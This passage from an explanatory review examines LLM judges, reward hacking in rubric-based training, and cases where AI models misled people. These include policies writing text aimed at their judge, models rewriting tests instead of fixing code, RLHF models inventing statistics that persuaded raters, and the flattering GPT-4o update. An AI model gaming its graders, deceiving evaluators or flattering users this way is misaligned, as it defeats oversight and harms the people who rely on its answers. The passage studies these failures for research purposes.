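The choice of oracle also affected the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when another Claude model supplied the correct verdicts, but tenth when GPT-4o did. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second with GPT-4o's verdicts and joint seventh with Claude's. GPT-4o also ranked this earlier version first when judging the models' answers directly, whereas people ranked it third. The earlier version's lead in GPT-4o's ranking was less than two points, so this result could be chance. The researchers regard the pattern as self-preference and suggest using several oracles to reduce it.

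### Honesty and safety

The test by Chen and colleagues comes closer to measuring honesty than a knowledge test does. Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits. For example, if a study found that a drug may help adults with mild asthma, changing "adults with mild asthma" to "people with asthma" widens the claim, and changing "may help" to "reliably helps" strengthens it. Human annotators determined the effect of each edit, so that the researchers weren't checking one model against another. Control edits changed only the presentation.

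At comparable settings, the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered what the claim asserted. All seven judges detected a wider scope more often than a stronger claim, by an average of 12 percentage points.

Judges could catch more exaggerations with a stricter threshold, but they would then change more verdicts after harmless edits. The 31.9% figure therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would be perfectly stable.

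Exaggeration is only one kind of dishonesty. To recognise a lie, a judge also needs evidence of what the model knew. The answer alone often doesn't show whether a false statement was an honest mistake, or whether a true one was meant to mislead.

One of the eight benchmarks that Mukherjee and Sitaram used was a dataset of human preferences from safety research. The 50 open-weight judges agreed with its labels on 56% of pairs, or 61% after averaging over both orders of each pair. Human labels of this kind are noisy, and these judges are much weaker than those that developers use for automated audits. The result is a reason to test a judge on safety before relying on it, but we can't infer from it how well the strongest judges would do.

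### Verdicts that contradict each other

An automated judge can contradict itself. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had judges score each response on its own from 1 to 5 and also compare responses in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of cases. In 15% of small groups of responses, the comparisons contradicted each other. For example, the judge might prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

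Some of these conflicts come from the coarse scale. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, both get a 4. Their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6, so the judge can reasonably prefer the first in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues reduced the conflicts to 15% by using a finer scale and averaging over the judge's probabilities. They reduced contradictory comparisons to 4% by using the same kind of information to break ties, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

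Yorke found that a judge's verdicts also change when it repeats the same comparison. GPT-4.1 compared the same two sets of answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts three times, with identical instructions and the setting that should minimise randomness. Between any two runs, an average of 21% of prompts had a different winner or changed to or from a tie. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall scores were within about one point of each other.

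Telling the judge to put factual and technical accuracy first lowered the overall score by only half a point but changed the outcome on 27% of prompts, 6.7 percentage points more than repeated runs alone would explain. Yorke didn't check which verdicts were correct, so it's unclear whether the new instructions made the judge more accurate. The averages may be stable enough to compare two models, but a developer using individual verdicts to flag unsafe responses would get noticeably different results from one run to the next.

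Repeating a test won't reveal every problem with an automated judge. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent from run to run, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias.

### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Automated tests of code avoid many of these problems, but a project can't always use code that passes them. The research organisation METR examined this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them.

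The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests.

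Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were for errors the tests had missed, where the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

The human baseline rests on only 47 changes, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The AI models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

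An earlier, smaller comparison found an even larger gap. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects, and its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that passed, and considered none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours people had originally spent on the tasks. The estimates were rough, and the reviewers didn't maintain either project.

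Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. This problem was less common in METR's sample, where maintainers who reviewed code that had failed the tests found valid solutions for only one of 27 problems.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept the code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote, covering correct behaviour, style and the project's conventions. This covers more of what matters to a project than tests alone. But Cognition acknowledges in *Introducing FrontierCode* that rubric grading is subjective, and it had to add several stages of review and adversarial testing to make the grades more reliable.

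## What happens when models are trained on a judge's verdicts?

The judge's own score almost always rises. In experiments from 2026, independent measures also rose at first, but later fell when the judge was weak. Stronger judges delayed or prevented the fall, though a policy could still learn to meet more of the listed criteria while getting worse at things the list left out. Researchers can miss this because they often test the trained policy with another LLM judge, which may make the same mistakes.

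### From a verdict to a change in the policy

In rubric-based training, the judge receives the prompt, one response and a list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the judge write a short explanation for each criterion and then answer true or false. Their instructions told it to answer true only if the response met every part of the criterion. This formula turns the answers into a reward:

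R = [Σ w · g (desirable criteria) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (undesirable criteria)] / Σ |w|

Here w is the criterion's weight, which is negative for things a response should avoid, and g is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining the likely cause and −2 for recommending antibiotics. A response that advises urgent care, doesn't explain the cause and doesn't mention antibiotics earns (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

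GRPO then compares responses to the same prompt. If four responses receive rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The first response is 1.4 standard deviations above average, so the update makes it more likely. The last response becomes less likely, and the middle two have no direct effect.

A judge can also give one overall score. Liu and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge in their experiments, averaged that score over the judge's probabilities, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gave a reward of 7.4. They also tried a judge that compares responses in pairs, where each response's reward was the share of the others it beat. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long.

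For DPO, the judge labels pairs before training. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, sampled five responses to each of 60,000 prompts and had a judge compare every pair, for 600,000 comparisons in total. For each prompt, the responses with the best and worst average results became the DPO pair. Because the judge isn't used during DPO itself, training can't keep uncovering new weaknesses in the judge. But choosing the best of five already favours responses that the judge overrates.

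### How far the scores diverge

Mahmoud and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They tested the models trained for medicine on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to a separate set of prompts.

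| Study | Policy | Training judge and subject | Steps | Training judge's score | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 475 | Peaked at or near the end | HealthBench: 29.3% at step 200, 27.7% at step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-120b, medicine | About 475 | Peaked at or near the end | HealthBench: 31.9% at step 350, then roughly level |
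| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 600 | Climbed to 72% | Claude: 31% at step 240, 28% at step 600 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini, science | 600 | About 88% over the last 200 steps | Claude: about 68% near step 200, 46% at step 600 |

A gap between Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores isn't evidence of reward hacking, because Claude may just be the stricter judge. But Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed difference in strictness would shift the whole curve and couldn't make Claude's score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rises. The fall could still be misleading if Claude's errors changed with the policy's style. The researchers also found that the policy's answers had become less varied and more like templates late in training, which makes reward hacking the likelier explanation.

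Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They counted a mark as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. On medical questions, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise with GPT-4o-mini, so the problem wasn't just a weakness of small policies.

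The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases the judge credited a response that met only part of a criterion, despite the instruction to require every part. In another 35% it credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest it accepted related content in place of the specific point.

The judges' scores on a test of fixed answers did little to predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with medical experts, the training judges GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b scored 76 and 80. The three models on the checking panel scored 80 to 81, so the panel wasn't clearly more accurate than gpt-oss-120b.

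### Random errors and errors that a policy can exploit

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts, wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones. If the errors are random, good answers earn 1 − b on average and bad ones earn a. The difference between them is

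1 − a − b

If a is 20% and b is 10%, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The policy learns more slowly, but still in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger did far more damage. In another study from the survey, a judge gave yes-or-no rewards on maths problems, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into responses that contained no answer. A third study used a reward model designed to assess steps of reasoning to score whole answers, and a small policy's accuracy on school maths fell from 71% to 31%.

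### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Training on the verdicts of a judge that applies its rubric correctly can still make a model worse if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to its starting model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts when they judged without it.

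On a scale of 1 to 7, the rubric-free scores rose by 1.1 for completeness but fell by 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. The trained policy's answers became 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but impossible to list every false statement an answer might contain.

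The rubric-free comparison was also slanted, in favour of the starting model's shorter answers. Its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but other instructions might have produced a smaller gap. The study's medical experts labelled answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policy, so we don't know whether doctors would prefer the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

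### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason first. They measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect agreement, and then trained policies with it:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
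| Plain, 14 billion, with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The last two judges had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that declined. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning led to more reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither did as well as the one that wrote nearly 1,000.

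The rising gold scores were misleading, however. For one Llama policy, the gold score rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed rapidly. The researchers read 100 of the policy's later responses and found that it consistently gave unhelpful answers along with text aimed at the judge. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this behaviour, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

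A judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning may have learned its blind spots as well as its standards. This would explain why policies trained with these judges got such high gold scores, while policies trained with the other judges learned tricks that the gold judge didn't reward.

### Testing the policy with another judge

The Llama policy's trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1. The policy scored about 90% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85%. A version trained with the pairwise judge scored 86% on hard prompts, almost the same as OpenAI's o3. These scores were already adjusted for style. Policies based on Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the trick doesn't always transfer.

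Researchers nevertheless often treat such benchmarks as confirmation that a new reward model works. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, present a generative reward model called STEP-GRM, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, present another. Both papers appeared in November 2026. In each, the reward model labelled pairs for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an LLM judge then scored the trained policy:

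| Source of DPO labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-RM, a single-number reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion parameters | 56.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8 billion parameters | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

These results show that the policies learned something another judge prefers on new prompts, but not whether their answers became more accurate or safer, because neither paper reports testing the trained policies with people or on questions with checkable answers. The papers also share five authors and the same baseline figures, so they don't independently confirm each other.

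More than half of the raw gain with STEP-GRM and RIGHTDIFF is associated with answer length. Controlling for length shrinks the gain over the starting model from 14.2 points to 5.9 with STEP-GRM and from 13.6 to 6.3 with RIGHTDIFF, and leaves an advantage over Skywork-RM of one point or less. Both papers conclude that the improvement doesn't come from longer answers, and the gain that remains supports this in part. Length control also can't rule out other features that a judge may overrate, such as a confident tone or text aimed at the judge.

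Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how a benchmark such as Arena-Hard can miss damage from training. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge they had set to give a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Training without the bonus raised a strict instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, however, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model. The two-point difference could be noise. When the researchers trained on medical prompts instead, the same bonus lowered the Arena-Hard score too.

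Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They generally started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training was making that feature more common anyway.

### How shared errors inflate a score

A simple model shows how much two judges' shared errors can matter. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and training favours responses that the first judge scores highly. If the relationships are linear, then

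benchmark gain / true gain = 1 + ρ · Var(error) / Var(quality)

The benchmark gain is the increase in the second judge's score, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors, which have the same variance. If the errors are uncorrelated, the benchmark gain equals the true gain on average. It is twice the true gain if the errors are perfectly correlated and vary as much as quality does.

Real judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has equally correlated errors, the usual formula for averaging puts that correlation, ρ, at about 0.44. The second judge would then overstate the true gain by 44% if errors vary as much as quality.

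Errors can also be shared because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how far each judge raises its own student's win rate above the two judges' average. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o raises its student's win rate by 10 points, or 20% of the average. Gemini does the same for its own student, so the leakage score is 20%.

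| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B students, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.0% |

If the two judges favour their students equally, a score of 28.7% means a student wins about 64% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 36% when the other student's teacher is. Scores on AlpacaEval followed a similar pattern but were mostly lower. The bias also grew with the share of training data that came from the related model.

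The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, so different origins don't always lead to different preferences. The score also doesn't show which judge is right. The main experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and training on a judge's verdicts could create a stronger link because the policy learns directly what that judge rewards.

It can be hard to tell from published results whether a judge is related to the source of the policy's training data. Li and colleagues count the two as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other or if they belong to the same family. Song lists judging across model families as a way to reduce favouritism, but this requires knowing where the training data came from, which many developers don't disclose. In the November experiments, the policy and both reward models were Qwen models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* doesn't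 name the benchmark judge, so readers can't check whether it was related to them.

### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Lai and colleagues found that a generative reward model can reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. Training that rewards only correct verdicts can make this more common.

STEP-GRM writes a list of criteria, decides which response each one favours and then gives an overall verdict. When Chen, Zhao and their co-authors removed the reward for sound decisions on individual criteria, the reward for correct overall verdicts kept growing during training, but the model's agreement with a separate checker on individual criteria collapsed. The checker is shown only one criterion at a time and not the overall verdict, so it can't simply favour the winning response.

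The researchers also tested the models on examples with human feedback, which another Qwen model helped turn into reference answers. Training only on final verdicts raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, a much smaller decline than the collapse during training. Full STEP-GRM training, which also rewards agreement with the checker and uses reference rubrics, raised verdict accuracy to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%.

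*RIGHTDIFF* reports the same problem with a different measure. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on human preferences only slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, but it raised the rate of correct verdicts without the right evidence from 10.8% to 22.5%. Rewarding the model for matching reference evidence lowered that rate to 4.6%. This reward also needed a limit on how many of the model's claims could count. Without the limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences between responses instead of 3.3, which gave it more chances to match the reference.

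Better reasons help people who read the verdicts, but neither paper shows that they lead to better policies. The DPO comparisons don't include a policy trained with a version of the same reward model that was trained only on verdicts. The policies' small lead over the other methods could therefore come from the base model or the data rather than the better reasoning.

### The case for using judges

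Training on judges' verdicts has raised scores on tasks where no program can check the answer. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the HealthBench score rose from about 23% to 32%. Training with Wang and colleagues' unmodified judge raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%. HealthBench also uses an LLM judge, but physicians wrote its criteria, so the gains aren't just agreement with a rubric that a model wrote.

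Even the weaker judges produced real gains early in training. On Yang and colleagues' medical prompts, the score from Claude rose for the first 240 steps, and the later decline removed only part of the improvement. A developer with a good outside measure could have stopped training near the peak.

Reference answers can make judges more accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without references, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Shi and colleagues gave 11 open models reference answers written by GPT-4o and told them how to use the answers to check facts and completeness. Average agreement with human labels rose to 79.1%, from 73.7% with their best prompt without references. One earlier prompt that supplied the reference with little guidance reached only 74.0%. Weaker judges benefited most from the references.

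The researchers then used references from DeepSeek-V3 to train two models. Each first learned to imitate the reference answers, then judged its own responses for DPO, either with or without the references:

| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, word overlap with references | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
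| Then DPO, self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Adding references to self-judging raised scores by 2 to 6 points, making it about as good as using the ArmoRM reward model. The references seem cheap for that gain, since writing all 60,000 cost about $40. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini also helped, though the gain on AlpacaEval was under 2 points.

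The final scores again came from LLM judges, two GPT-4 models. DeepSeek-V3 scores 85 on AlpacaEval and 95 on Arena-Hard, so a policy could raise its score by copying DeepSeek's style without becoming more accurate. On Arena-Hard, rewarding word overlap with DeepSeek's answers achieved about 60% of the gain from reference-guided judging. On AlpacaEval it achieved only about 10%, so copying words can't explain most of the improvement there. References also brought a substantial gain for both trained models on coding and maths prompts, where the judge can check responses against a correct answer.

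## Has the gap appeared with human raters and in deployed systems?

The gap has appeared both with human raters and in deployed systems. In a 2024 experiment, RLHF made small language models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but the answers hardly improved. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers have also found that models that learn to cheat on coding rewards can start to misbehave in unrelated situations.

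The experiments are the best evidence that the training signal causes such problems, because developers of commercial models rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to trace bad behaviour to a particular reward.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the trained models on two tasks with known answers, which let the researchers check those judgments. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

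The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. They did three runs, each with a different reward:

- For reading with a task-specific reward, the reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind.
- For reading with a general reward, it learned from about 39,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, raters had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests, and the researchers wanted a reward that resembled the raters' verdicts.

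The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts. A developer who chose an assessor by its agreement with people would therefore have preferred the reward's two easy tests to the full set of tests that determined correctness.

People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

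| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't be due to the trained model getting different questions wrong.

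A developer who asked only whether people approved of the answers would have reported a clear improvement. The contractors' preference for InstructGPT's answers likewise showed only that they approved of them, though Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often the model invented information.

The raters checked programs at least as carefully after RLHF as before. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most of the readers and for nine of the ten students. With so few students, though, the increase for programming barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

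RLHF had made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, but afterwards it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on running simple tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed only 27% of the full tests for its problem, compared with 58% for the starting model's attempt. But it passed every test the rater wrote, while the starting model's programs often failed the rater's first test.

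The researchers also ran a control in which PPO used true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than it had with the flawed reward. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so nobody could have read all of it in three minutes. Raters were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. The study also used only two tasks, small models and yes-or-no verdicts. A more capable model might earn the same reward mostly by giving correct answers, though its remaining mistakes could be harder to find.

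Developers who check a few answers by hand could be misled in the same way as the raters. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance on their own model's programs. In earlier work, a similar detector was almost perfect at finding flaws that researchers had deliberately trained a model to put in its code. Their detector may have done worse because the reward gave their model no reason to distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that passed the same two tests.

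### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It started restoring the previous version the next day.

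OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with a different weight, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

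The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.8, while a signal based on user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the feedback signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.82. Now suppose another team adds a second signal with the same scores and weight as the feedback signal. The main signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.80. A test of either added signal without the other would have shown the honest answer still winning.

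OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, where a small share of users tried the new version, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Several were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.
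- OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they used some of the same information as the new reward. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model would score higher on both the reward and the tests. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something that the A/B tests didn't show.

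After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, and planned an optional early trial for some users. In its first explanation, it had also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and change its training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

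The episode is realistic evidence that a model can please users and still behave badly, but weaker evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the new feedback signal. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't say in either explanation how much more often the updated model flattered people, so outsiders can't estimate how much each change contributed.

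### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

A coding reward can teach a model to cheat, for example by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding rewards became misaligned more broadly. Safety training that resembled ordinary chat fixed their behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. Telling the models during training that this cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment.

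*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment clearly increased when models started to reward hack, and there was no such increase in runs where the model never learned to. This comparison alone can't prove that reward hacking was the cause, because runs where the model learns to reward hack may differ from the others in other ways.

In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers trained some models with inoculation prompts, which present reward hacking as acceptable in that setting. These models had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. If cheating were enough to cause the wider misalignment, the prompts should have made little difference.

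One explanation is that training teaches a model something general about how to behave. A model that earns rewards by doing what it knows people don't want may become more willing to ignore people's wishes elsewhere. If the instructions allow the cheat, the model can take the same action and still be obedient.

However, getting a model to say that cheating is acceptable doesn't seem to be enough to prevent wider misalignment. The researchers also trained a model on synthetic documents meant to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, and judged its own cheating less harshly. But the training didn't prevent the wider misalignment, as the paper's subtitle reports.

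On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another possible mechanism, called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward rather than doing what its designers intended. OpenAI compares this to an X-ray classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took the image rather than the signs of disease. The classifier's answers look correct until the hospital no longer predicts disease. Similarly, a reward-seeking model could behave well in chat because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour there, and still cheat on a coding task where it expects cheating to be rewarded.

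Good behaviour in one setting therefore may not carry over to another. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws. The system prompt during training was "You are a malicious, evil assistant," which was meant to limit the bad behaviour to that instruction. But the trained models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under some harmless system prompts. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code didn't, so the prompts alone didn't cause the misaligned answers.

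This experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, with no reward for cheating, so it only indirectly supports Anthropic's finding about chat and agentic tasks. But it shows that a test with one system prompt can miss misalignment that appears with another.

More recent work suggests the problem extends beyond one set of experiments. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour.

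These results suggest that training on the coding reward's mistakes can change how the model behaves in conversations the reward never scored. An accuracy test for the reward could find that it accepts some bad programs, but would not detect this effect.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a stricter process than in April 2025. It describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use.

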